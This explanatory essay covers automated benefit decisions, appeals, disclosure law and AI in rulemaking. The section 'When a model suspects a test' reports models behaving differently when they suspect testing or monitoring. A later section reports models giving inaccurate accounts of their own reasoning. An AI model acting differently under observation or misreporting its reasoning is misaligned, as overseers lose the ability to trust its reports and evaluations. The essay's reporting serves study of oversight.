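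The yearly reviews never caught this fault, though their samples were probably large enough to include it. Even if it had affected only one pensioner in a thousand at any time, samples of about 3,500 would have included three or four such people a year. Services Australia's own inquiry noted that the agency trained staff to trust the system's calculations, taught them little about calculating payments by hand, and did not independently recalculate payments on any scale. Reviewers who rely on a system's calculations to check that system will probably repeat its mistakes.

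### When a model suspects a test

A language model may behave differently when it is being tested, unlike a program that adds up payslips. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has said its models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour. A good score could then show only how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

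Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found this for all six models they compared in safety tests and similar real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a great deal. Naming the wrong purpose moved them in the opposite direction from naming the right one. If an office checks for bias by submitting two files identical except for the claimant's name, a model may guess the purpose, so the office should submit the files weeks apart, among ordinary claims.

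The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, published findings in December 2026 on how well people can monitor AI agents. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people keep track of these agents are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Models also sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The institute studied agents that carry out long tasks, so its results apply more to a system that gathers evidence and updates records by itself than to one that returns a single estimate.

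Developers now combine fixed tests with monitoring during use and with audits that deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes. A benefits office has an advantage because it can choose claims for a second decision after the system has dealt with them. When the system handles the warehouse worker's claim, neither it nor anyone else can know whether her file will be in the sample. If the system's error rate is much higher in this sample than in the parallel run, the office should stop relying on the earlier result. An agent that can edit files could still alter the evidence, so the office should keep the original documents and a log of the agent's actions where the agent cannot change them.

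### Duties to assess and disclose

Canada has required assessments since 2019, under a directive from the Treasury Board, which oversees federal administration. Before a department launches a system that makes or supports decisions about people, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers place the system on one of four levels, based on how serious and how reversible its effects could be. Departments have stricter duties at higher levels, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. Departments must publish the completed questionnaire.

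The questionnaire makes a department think about harm early, but the department fills it in itself. The answers describe a planned system, so they can't show, for example, that it will get 30 per cent of claims from people with irregular incomes wrong. The directive's less well-known requirements may therefore be more useful: departments must test for bias before launch, monitor the results, and publish information on how effective the system is.

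In the United States, a White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to government services. Agencies must test such AI before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it afterwards and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using it, though their chief AI officers may grant waivers. Under a companion memorandum, M-25-22, agencies that buy AI must secure the right to keep evaluating it.

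An American agency decides which of its own systems are high-impact, and the memorandum does not require it to publish the full assessment. The public mainly sees the inventories of AI uses that Congress has required since 2022. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a paper for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Skerry (2026) argues that the memorandum puts speed and innovation ahead of the public. This criticism seems too harsh on the testing duties, but publishing an inventory that lists a system without its error rate does little to answer it.

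Australia's freedom of information law requires agencies to publish the rules and practices they use in making decisions. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) searched the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. It checked whether a member of the public could find out, with simple searches, if an agency was automating decisions. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* gives the results.

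| What the agency published about automated decisions | Agencies |
|---|---|
| That it uses them | 4 (17%) |
| A mention, without confirming that it uses them | 9 (39%) |
| Nothing | 10 (43%) |

An agency may have the authority to automate decisions and never use it, so the other 83 per cent were not necessarily hiding anything. The OAIC looked for outside evidence of automation, such as news reports, rather than asking the agencies, and found it for two that had disclosed nothing. So four of the six agencies with any sign of automation had disclosed it. But those four were unclear about how they used it, and none of the 23 agencies had published a policy on it.

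The OAIC has since drafted guidelines under which agencies should publish their use of automated decisions, and the Law Council of Australia's *Consultation on Part 13 of the FOI Guidelines* refers to them with approval. Mondaq, which republishes articles by law firms, reports that from 10 December 2026 organisations covered by the privacy law will also have to disclose when a program makes or substantially shapes decisions that significantly affect people. Their privacy policies will have to state the kinds of decision involved and the personal information the program uses. The disability scheme must also publish its draft rules for evaluative automation a week before making them.

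None of these Australian duties requires an agency to publish how often its system is wrong. A benefits office could do so on one page, listing how many claims it checked, how it chose them, how many mistakes of each kind the system made for each group, and when the system was last changed. The page should also include the rules the system applies, if the office has a written record of them. Services Australia told the auditors that it has no document listing the age pension rules in ISIS.

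## Giving reasons and hearing appeals

A published error rate helps a minister decide whether to keep a system, but it can't show the warehouse worker whether her own refusal was a mistake. To find out, she has to contest it. The office must tell her that it used a system, since otherwise she will probably assume that an official read her hospital letter. It must also give her reasons specific to her claim. Someone with the whole record and the power to change the result must then review the claim. The office must correct any mistake within a set time, because winning after two years is of limited use if she has already lost her flat.

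Even a tribunal with wide powers can do little for a claimant who doesn't know what to argue against. If the office writes, "You do not meet the medical conditions for this payment," she can only reply that she is ill. A better letter would read: "We refused your claim because we expect you to be able to sit through a working day within six months. A computer program made this estimate from your doctor's report, your age and your occupation. It had no record of hospital treatment. If you have had any, send us the hospital's letter by 30 April and an official will decide your claim again." She could then see that the hospital's letter had never arrived.

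Reasons also affect whether people accept a decision. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) draws on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when the authority explains them clearly. Where an agency can't explain every output, Abiri suggests that it publish stable principles for the system, send short letters in plain language when a decision has serious consequences, and offer a predictable way to get a decision reviewed. But aiming for acceptance is risky, because a courteous letter may persuade people to accept wrongful refusals as well as correct ones. If appeals fall after the agency improves its letters, it should check whether its mistakes have fallen too.

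### How much procedure is enough

No office can hold a hearing before every decision. American courts use a test from a case much like the warehouse worker's to decide how much procedure the Constitution requires. George Eldridge received disability benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 the authorities concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that he was no longer disabled, and stopped the payments. He could have a hearing only afterwards, but he wanted one first, as the Supreme Court had required for welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970. The trial court agreed with him. According to the text reprinted by the Social Security Administration, it reasoned that disability decisions may involve subjective judgements based on conflicting evidence.

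The Supreme Court reversed this in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). It weighed what the person could lose, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the safeguard's cost. The Court noted that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need. It also considered written medical reports fairly reliable and expected anyone who won an appeal to receive full back pay. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture and were all sleeping in one bed.

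To apply the test to the benefits office, suppose it has been paying the warehouse worker $350 a week and the system now predicts that she has recovered. The system makes the same prediction about 1,000 people a year and is wrong about 80 of them. The office could stop all 1,000 people's payments immediately and leave them to appeal, which takes 26 weeks. Or an official could first talk to each person for an hour, which would prevent 50 of the 80 mistakes.

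At $60 an hour, the conversations cost $60,000, or $1,200 for each mistake prevented. Each of those 50 people would otherwise go without $9,100 while waiting for an appeal, so the safeguard looks well worth having. But if it takes two weeks to arrange the conversations, the office will pay an extra $700 to each of the 920 people who really have recovered. That $644,000 raises the cost to about $14,000 per mistake. The office can avoid most of this extra cost by running the forecast two weeks before each award is due for review, so that the conversations don't delay decisions. The comparison also counts every dollar equally, although losing $350 harms someone with no other income far more than spending an extra $350 harms the public.

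Courts usually have to guess how likely a procedure is to produce mistakes. An office that tests its system has measured this, and can offer more procedure where it helps most. A conversation with an official does little when the only question is whether three payslips were added correctly. It helps much more when the claimant has an irregular income, since the system often gets those claims wrong, or when the official must judge what work someone can reasonably be expected to do.

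The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the test values procedures only for making decisions more accurate and ignores dignity and equality. He was right that these matter. Even if a conversation never changed the result, the worker would still have some claim to put her case to a person before losing her income. The test works better as a minimum, because an office that fails it is withholding a safeguard whose burden would be smaller than the harm it prevents.

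### What European law makes an office explain

When a decision falls under Article 22 of the GDPR, the person concerned has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to get from the personal data to the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

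The benefits office could tell the warehouse worker, for example, that the program would have predicted 14 months of incapacity instead of six if it had received her hospital letter. Comparisons like this are easy to understand, but the office can choose unhelpful ones. It may also be true that the program would have predicted 14 months if she were ten years older, but telling her that would give her nothing to check or correct. The office should start with facts that may be missing or wrong.

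Article 86 of the EU's AI Act usually lets people ask for a clear explanation of a decision that significantly and adversely affects them, if an organisation based it on the output of a high-risk system. The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human took part in the decision, but only where EU law does not already provide such a right. Because it is limited to high-risk systems, claimants may get little use from it until the EU's postponed rules on those systems apply.

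Suppliers often resist explaining a system by claiming that its workings are a trade secret. In the Austrian case, the Court held that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot impose a blanket ban on access in such cases. This compromise is workable because the warehouse worker needs to know which facts counted against her and has little use for the program's code. The tribunal needs enough information to check that the office has told her the truth.

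American judges have reached similar results through the constitutional right to due process. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026) describes a 27-year-old woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities, whose annual Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a proprietary algorithm. She could no longer stay in her family home. The court found that the contractor had not disclosed which factors the algorithm used or given an individual rationale for its result. In a 2017 case about a school district that rated teachers with a secret program, a federal judge in Houston reasoned that if such secrecy made a fair process impossible, the right remedy was to strike down the policy and leave the trade secret intact. A benefits office can avoid this outcome if, before signing a contract, it secures the right to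 explain refusals. If the supplier will not agree, the office should buy a different system.

### Whether a language model's reasons are the real ones

An office that sends out 30,000 refusals a year will be tempted to let a language model write the letters. If the same model also recommended the refusals, the letters may give plausible reasons that had little to do with the result, and people may assume that these are the real ones.

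A language model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong or incomplete. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, traced how a model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, another Anthropic team added hints to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its displayed reasoning only 25 per cent of the time on average. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, did so 39 per cent of the time.

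Those models are now old, but nobody can yet identify a newer model's real reasons with confidence. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that fully explaining how a model works had proved difficult. Lindsey's team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into words, but does not yet think such tools are reliable enough to be the main defence against unsafe behaviour. Lack and colleagues add that users often see only a summary of a model's reasoning, which a smaller model may have written. They would discourage organisations from asking models to give users reasons at all.

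Officials do not always know their own reasons either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, and shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics hold software to a standard of transparency that human decision-makers do not meet.

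Their argument is a good reply to anyone who would bar an office from using a model until scientists can fully explain it. It is a weaker defence of letting the model write refusal letters. A tribunal can question an official who has signed a reason, and colleagues can ask why the next similar claim was decided differently. One official's self-deception affects only that official's cases, whereas a model may invent the same kind of reason in every letter.

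An office can test an automated system's reasons more directly than an official's, because it can run the system again on a changed file, whereas an official would remember the original. Suppose the office takes 200 refusals for which the letter gave a missing medical report as the reason. It adds a suitable report to a copy of each file and runs the system several times. If 140 of the refusals become awards, the office sent the other 60 people to get a report that would not have won them an award. Some of those claims may have failed for a second reason, but then the letter should have included it.

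A program with fixed rules already records the rules it applied, and the office needs a language model only to put them into plainer words. For an evaluative judgement, the official should write down the decisive reason before a model drafts the letter, so that the model explains that reason instead of supplying one.

### A million appeals a month in South Africa

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults whom the pandemic had left without enough to live on. It now pays R370 a month, less than half the official food poverty line of R855. Under regulations from April 2022, people could apply only online, and the government relied on automated checks of their bank accounts and its own databases.

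The legal scholar Mark Gaffley told allAfrica that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala 2025), the judgment in a challenge to the regulations, reports that approvals dropped from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. Automation can't explain the whole drop, because the same regulations lowered the income limit from R595 a month to R350. After a legal settlement raised the limit to R624, approvals rose to 8.3 million in March 2023.

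The automated checks excluded people who qualified. The bank check treated any deposit as income, even money an applicant was holding for someone else. The databases listed people as employed or as students long after they had left their jobs or studies. One 2021 report estimated that out-of-date records could wrongly exclude 35 per cent of eligible applicants, or about 4.5 million people.

Applicants who were refused had 90 days to appeal on the same online platform, according to Acts Online's *Regulations relating to COVID-19 Social Relief of Distress*. They chose a reason from a list, and an independent tribunal decided the appeal. But the regulations did not allow new evidence, so an applicant wrongly listed as employed in the database could not submit a letter from their former employer.

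Westerdale reported in *Sassa turns down over 98% of more than 10 million SRD grant* that the government had approved about 2 per cent of roughly 10 million appeals. The official in charge of appeals credited better data checks, and said most people now realised an appeal might not help them. The low success rate is poor evidence that the original refusals were right, because the appeals relied on the same data. In *An inspection of administrative reviews*, British inspectors examined the Home Office's internal reviews of its own decisions. They made the general point that the share of decisions overturned indicates the quality of the originals only if the reviews are sound and people regard them as an effective remedy.

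In January 2025 Twala ruled against the government on nearly every point. The judge ordered the government to accept applications at its offices, let people submit new evidence on appeal, and count only regular income and support. Twala also struck down the regulations behind the bank and database checks, concluding that the government had used the checks to save money by keeping eligible people out. The government had already conceded in court that its appeal process was too narrow.

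The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. According to *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026), the government's lawyers argued that 15 million people were on the system and that replacing automation with human processing would cause "administrative paralysis". They added that people whom the databases wrongly excluded could appeal and have their information corrected. The judges asked why people too poor to buy a phone could not get help at an office. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that counsel for the challengers put appeals at a million a month, with 99 per cent refused, and called this a "massive red flag". The Global Center on AI Governance, which took part as a friend of the court, argued that anyone refused support by an automated decision is owed individual and intelligible reasons. The court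 had not ruled by late November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

The government's concern about scale is serious, because if officials spent an hour on each of a million appeals a month, the country would need about 7,300 full-time staff for appeals alone. At ten minutes each, it would need about 1,200, but that may be too little time to discover much. It would be better to reduce the number of appeals. A rule that ignores one-off deposits, or a database that drops people when they lose their jobs, would remove the grounds for many appeals without anyone reading a file. The government could also let applicants submit a letter without abandoning automation.

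### The mistakes that nobody appeals

Even a fair appeal system corrects only the mistakes that people bring to it. Suppose that half of the benefits office's 5,000 mistakes a year are wrongful refusals. If 10 per cent of the 2,500 wrongly refused applicants appeal and all of them win, the other 2,250 refusals still stand. In practice, the tribunal will also wrongly reject some of the appeals.

Irregular incomes account for 3,000 of the system's 5,000 mistakes and, assuming the same proportion, 1,500 of its 2,500 wrongful refusals. If all 1,500 come from treating one good month as typical of the year, most of the wrongful refusals have a common cause. One successful appeal could reveal it, if somebody traces the mistake back to the instruction.

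| What happens | Wrongful refusals corrected | Left standing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% appeal and 70% of them win | 175 | 2,325 |
| 10% appeal and all of them win | 250 | 2,250 |
| 20% appeal and 70% of them win | 350 | 2,150 |
| The office reopens the 1,500 with the common cause; 10% of the others appeal and 70% of them win | 1,570 | 930 |

Reopening similar cases does far more than improving the tribunal or encouraging people to use it. During Robodebt, nobody was required to connect the tribunals' rulings to the averaging rule.

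A group challenge is one way to force the connection. A think tank and a campaign group brought the South African case in the public interest, and they could show the court statistics on millions of applications. A single applicant would have had only one refusal to show, and the government could have ended the case by paying that person R370 a month. But group challenges are slow. The South African groups went to court in July 2023 and were still waiting for a final answer more than three years later. Such challenges also need lawyers and money, so they tend to address only the largest failures.

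A duty to reopen similar cases would apply even if nobody sued. A British example shows that reopening cases can help many people, but that the law can limit how much they recover. From 2011 the Department for Work and Pensions moved people from older disability benefits to a new one, and failed to check whether many of them qualified for an extra means-tested amount. It later reviewed about 600,000 files and paid arrears to more than 100,000 people. At first it planned to pay arrears only from the date of a 2014 tribunal ruling. When a ruling corrects the department's reading of the law, British social security law generally limits what other claimants can recover for the period before that ruling. The department agreed to go back further after the charity Child Poverty Action Group took it to court.

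Abiri recommends remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules". For the benefits office, this could mean that after every successful appeal, a named official records whether the mistake came from something specific to that claim or from an instruction, data source or model version that other claims share. If the cause is shared, the office should stop using the faulty item, find every claim it affected, and decide those claims again without waiting to be asked. The office can only do this if it has logged which model version and documents it used for each claim. The same search will find people who were overpaid because of the fault. The office should correct their future payments, but it has a weak case for reclaiming money that it paid by its own mistake and that they have since spent.

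### Appeals written with AI

More people may appeal now that a language model can write the appeal for them. *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Boughey, 2026) reports that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. The effect on waiting times is less clear. The British government's *Tribunal statistics quarterly January to March 2026* shows that social security, immigration and employment cases all took longer on average in 2025/26 than the year before, but tribunals can slow down for many reasons.

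A program that turns the warehouse worker's account of the missing hospital letter into a clear argument helps her. It is less helpful if it adds eight pages of irrelevant law or cites a ruling that does not exist. Suppose 1,500 of the 30,000 people the office refuses each year used to appeal, including 250 who were wrongly refused, and AI triples both numbers. The tribunal could now correct 750 mistakes instead of 250. But if it can hear only 2,000 appeals a year, 2,500 will still be waiting at the end of the first year, and hearing those will take another 15 months.

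Making each appeal quicker to handle would be a better way to shorten the queue than charging a fee, which would discourage the poorest claimants whether or not they had good cases. If the refusal letter gives specific facts and reasons, claimants can use the appeal form to say which are wrong and give their evidence, and an official can concede the obvious mistakes within two weeks. The tribunal can also group appeals that challenge the same instruction and hear one first. Britain's tax tribunal closed more cases in 2025/26 mainly because it had decided several lead cases, which settled many similar appeals.

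Tribunals may want their own software to cope with the extra work. A program that groups appeals raising the same point would help, and a judge can quickly check the groups. But the tribunal should not let the office's system decide which appeals have merit, because that system would probably repeat its mistakes.

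## Using automated systems to write rules and give expert advice

The officials and tribunals who decide the warehouse worker's claim apply rules that other people wrote. A mistake in a regulation affects every claim under it. Agencies now use AI to help write regulations as well as apply them, and most documented examples come from the United States.

Suppose the benefits office wants to require every medical report to be less than six months old, and has to consult the public on new rules, as American agencies normally do. Its staff gather evidence on how often older reports mislead officials. They compare options, such as a limit of 12 months or an exception for conditions that never improve. They draft the rule and a preamble that justifies it, read the public's comments, and publish a final version with reasons.

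### What AI does at each stage

Agencies have long used software to gather evidence. According to Skerry, the Food and Drug Administration used AI in 2016 to search reports of harm from medicines for links that nobody had noticed. Such a link is only a lead for pharmacologists to test.

Choosing what to change involves more judgement. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the US Treasury has reported a tool that can pick out regulations to repeal and draft the documents. In the summer of 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, offered the housing department a tool called SweetREX. It recommends whether to keep, delete or partly delete each housing regulation, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*. Lawyers review the recommendations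 and staff make the final decisions. But under the instructions deletion is the default, and anyone who disagrees must explain why in writing, so DOGE had chosen its preferred outcome before anyone ran the software. It is unclear whether the department has repealed any rule as a result.

The best-known plan is for drafting regulations. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation intended to write them with Google's Gemini. ProPublica relied on department records, notes of a meeting and interviews with six employees. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and added, "We want good enough."

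There is strong evidence that the plan exists, but little of what it has produced. One employee recalled that the document Gemini generated at the demonstration seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself. Another, who had attended a briefing on the matter, told ProPublica that the department had used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted Zerzan's claim that the department was leading the way, and one called it marketing.

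Agencies also use AI to analyse public comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention does so with a generative tool, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. In May 2025 the British government announced that its Consult tool had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, with results close to those of officials. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) write that American proposals rarely attract 100,000 comments, though two recently did. They add that the law requires agencies to consider the substance of comments, not the number.

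DOGE estimated that SweetREX would review more than 100,000 comments in 2.4 hours, compared with about 36 hours for staff. But 36 hours allows only 1.3 seconds per comment, so it cannot be the time staff would need to read each one.

Sorting comments by theme can hide the most important one. Suppose 100,000 people comment on the six-month limit, mostly by sending copies of a few letters. One rural clinic writes that its patients see a spine specialist only every nine months, so for three months in every nine they could not have a valid report. A model might file this with 3,000 general complaints about waiting times. If it misfiles 40 such comments, a random check of 500 has about a four in five chance of finding none of them. It would be safer to use software to remove the duplicates and have people read the rest. If 5,000 distinct comments remain, reading them at five minutes each takes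 about 417 hours, or a quarter of a staff year.

AI also makes duplicate comments harder to recognise, because a campaign can give every supporter a differently worded letter. Skerry reports that Southern California's air pollution authority rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving over 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. The comments may not have changed the vote, but the case gives agencies a reason to check whether the people named on comments sent them.

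At the last stage, the agency answers the significant comments and gives its reasons. In October 2025 the National Student Legal Defense Network, an advocacy group, sued the Department of Education to find out how much it had used AI in rulemaking. The group believed the department had used AI to review comments and to respond to them.

### How courts check experts

Judges cannot redo an agency's medical research, so they mostly examine how the agency reached its decision. They start from the *administrative record*, the material the agency had when it decided. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a case about a motorway through a park in Memphis, the Supreme Court refused to rely on explanations that officials had prepared for the lawsuit.

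If an agency used a model to sort public comments, the record should contain the original comments, the summaries that officials used, the prompt and the model version. Without these, a clinic that sent a letter can't tell whether the model left it out or an official dismissed it. But agencies usually leave internal drafts out of the record, and may argue that prompts are drafts too.

An official does not have to read every letter personally. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that whoever decides must consider the evidence, but allowed assistants to sift and analyse it first. An agency could argue that a model is another such assistant. The argument seems reasonable if officials check the model's summaries against the letters, but not if they see only the summaries.

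The reasons must also be the agency's own. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court set aside an order of the Securities and Exchange Commission because the Commission's stated legal grounds were wrong, even though other grounds might have supported the order. The Commission issued much the same order again with better reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947. Under the 1943 decision, an agency's lawyers cannot defend a regulation by offering a new justification in court.

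A language model makes it easy to comply with *Chenery* on paper. Suppose the minister wants the six-month limit only to cut spending, and asks a model to justify it on medical grounds before publication. The justification would be in the record from the start, but it would be invented. The Supreme Court rejected such a justification in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), where the evidence showed that officials had contrived the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. But such evidence rarely comes to light. As with refusal letters, officials should therefore write down their main reasons before a model drafts the preamble.

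A chatbot's records can provide that kind of evidence. In 2025 two DOGE employees gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. DOGE used the answers to cancel more than 1,400 grants. According to *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026), the government told a federal court that the answers had merely provided context. In May 2026 the court rejected this defence because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The ruling suggests that officials who adopt a model's reasons will have to defend them as their own, but the violations it found were of free speech and equal protection, so it does not settle what *Chenery* requires of a regulation.

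Judges also take a *hard look* at whether the agency considered the important aspects of the problem and connected the evidence to its choice. In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), an agency in the Transportation Department had repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because manufacturers planned to install belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency, mainly because it had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency therefore needs good reasons to repeal a rule as well as to make one. A SweetREX recommendation to repeal a rule because a statute does not require it would not be enough, since the rule might still do a great deal of good.

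One neglected objection can stop a national programme. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a plan to control air pollution that drifts between states. It thought the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer comments asking whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out. If the benefits office overlooked the clinic's letter, it could not defend itself by saying that a model had done the sorting. But if the office had noticed the problem and dealt with it, using a model would not make the regulation unlawful.

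Judges no longer defer to agencies on what the law means. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* (1984), under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. An agency's experience may still persuade a judge, and Congress may still give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to do what is "appropriate". But a legal analysis that an agency gets from a model has no special authority in court, and it may be less persuasive than an official's if nobody who has worked with the statute helped to produce it.

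### Five lessons, and their limits

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on this body of law for five lessons about using AI to govern AI, for example to set the risk level at which a developer must test a model more thoroughly. The lessons also apply to other expert work, but each runs into a difficulty.

| Lesson | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The law can give experts room to work and still keep them to their purpose | Many of its controls work because officials fear the consequences, which a model does not |
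| Delegate for specific, limited purposes, and keep some matters for people | American courts accept very broad delegations, so legislators would have to write the limits themselves |
| Required reasons and procedures can partly make up for not understanding the expert | A model can produce plausible reasons at almost no cost |
| Public participation improves decisions and makes them more legitimate | It does so only if someone able to change the draft learns what the public wrote |
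| Relying on somebody more expert is sometimes wise | The principal needs evidence that a model is more expert on the question at hand |

Caputo suggests that researchers may eventually reduce the third difficulty by examining a model's workings more closely than anyone can examine an official's mind. For now, an office can at least check each factual claim in a preamble against the record.

### The fourth settlement

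In a later article, Caputo argues that AI could make government easier to check. American law has been through three "settlements", each of which let government take on harder problems while keeping it accountable. The first came with the railways, the second with the Depression, and the third with complex science and courts' deference to agencies under *Chevron*. Each time, overseers who could not judge the substance of a decision relied more on procedure, until the procedures became hard to follow. For example, a recent rule that changed one number, the limit on fine particles in the air, took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble.

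Caputo thinks the Supreme Court is now moving power to institutions it finds easier to understand. *Loper Bright* gave more power to judges. In June 2026, *Trump v. Slaughter* ended the 90-year-old precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo thinks this shift makes government simpler but deprives it of expertise it needs.

The proposed fourth settlement would use AI to make complicated decisions easier to understand. A chatbot could explain the six-month limit to the warehouse worker, show her the evidence behind it, and help her describe how it would affect her. The office would group the comments by issue and publish how much weight it gave to each kind. Under "deference to audit", judges would presume that the technical parts of a decision were reasonable if independent auditors had checked the AI system behind them. A challenger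 could still win by proving a specific fault. When a decision depends on a conflict of values, AI would set out the choices and people would decide.

The economist James Broughel doubts that agencies would use the technology this way. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), he predicts "scrutability theater", in which agencies with unchanged incentives produce better-looking justifications for the same decisions. He would rather hold agencies accountable for outcomes. Caputo agrees that agencies need the right incentives. The two proposals are compatible, since the benefits office could publish an audit of its model and, a year later, the number of people who lost their payments only because a report was seven months old.

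Caputo also says the theory would be wrong if the effort of oversight grew at least as fast as the complexity of the decisions, because the audits would then become one more layer of procedure. The theory depends heavily on the assumption that checking an answer usually takes less work than producing it. That is true of a sum or a quotation, but much less clearly true of a claim that a preamble has covered every important study, because the person checking has to look for what is missing. The chatbot raises a similar problem, since the agency that wants the rule would control how the chatbot explains it. Caputo would require agencies to present the strongest alternatives and would have outsiders check samples of the chatbot's answers.

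### The case for keeping AI out

Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in making regulations, but proposes safeguards because it expects agencies to use it anyway. Skerry argues in the group's paper that agencies already know which rules the public needs and that the main obstacle is opposition from companies and politicians. This may well be true of major new protections, but it is less convincing for routine maintenance, such as finding wrong cross-references in some 190,000 pages of federal regulations. The National Academy of Public Administration suggests that software that tags the text of rules could reveal duplication and help people find the parts that concern them.

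Skerry's stronger point is that checking an AI-written record might take longer than having experts build it themselves, because staff would have to verify every source and look for omissions. This depends on the task, and an agency could test it by timing two teams on the same small rule, one using AI and one not. The Transportation Department may find careful checking particularly difficult, since ProPublica reports that it had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees after January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers.

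Skerry also objects that AI cannot make the moral judgements that regulation requires. Officials should make these judgements, for the same reason that citizens and their representatives should choose the ends of policy. But officials could still ask a model to list who would gain and lose from a six-month limit. Skerry's comparison of AI to predictive text on a phone is a poor guide to systems that now prove difficult theorems. The safeguards are more convincing, especially disclosing where an agency used AI and publishing reports that compare the AI's results with people's.

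### Expert work without an answer key

Much of scientific advisers' work involves judgements that cannot be checked with a proof checker or against payroll records, such as which studies matter, which uncertainty is serious and which question to investigate next. Two tests from 2026 suggest that AI is still unreliable at such judgements.

In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, which measures models' judgement about research. Models chose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Random guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, so even the best model may have had little skill at the task. In a November rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, Sarah Wang found that two newer models scored near chance and one below it. With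 so few pairs, the low score may be due to chance, but the rerun gives no sign that newer models are better.

People disagree with the labels on almost a quarter of the pairs, so some of the labels may be wrong, or some pairs may have no clear answer.

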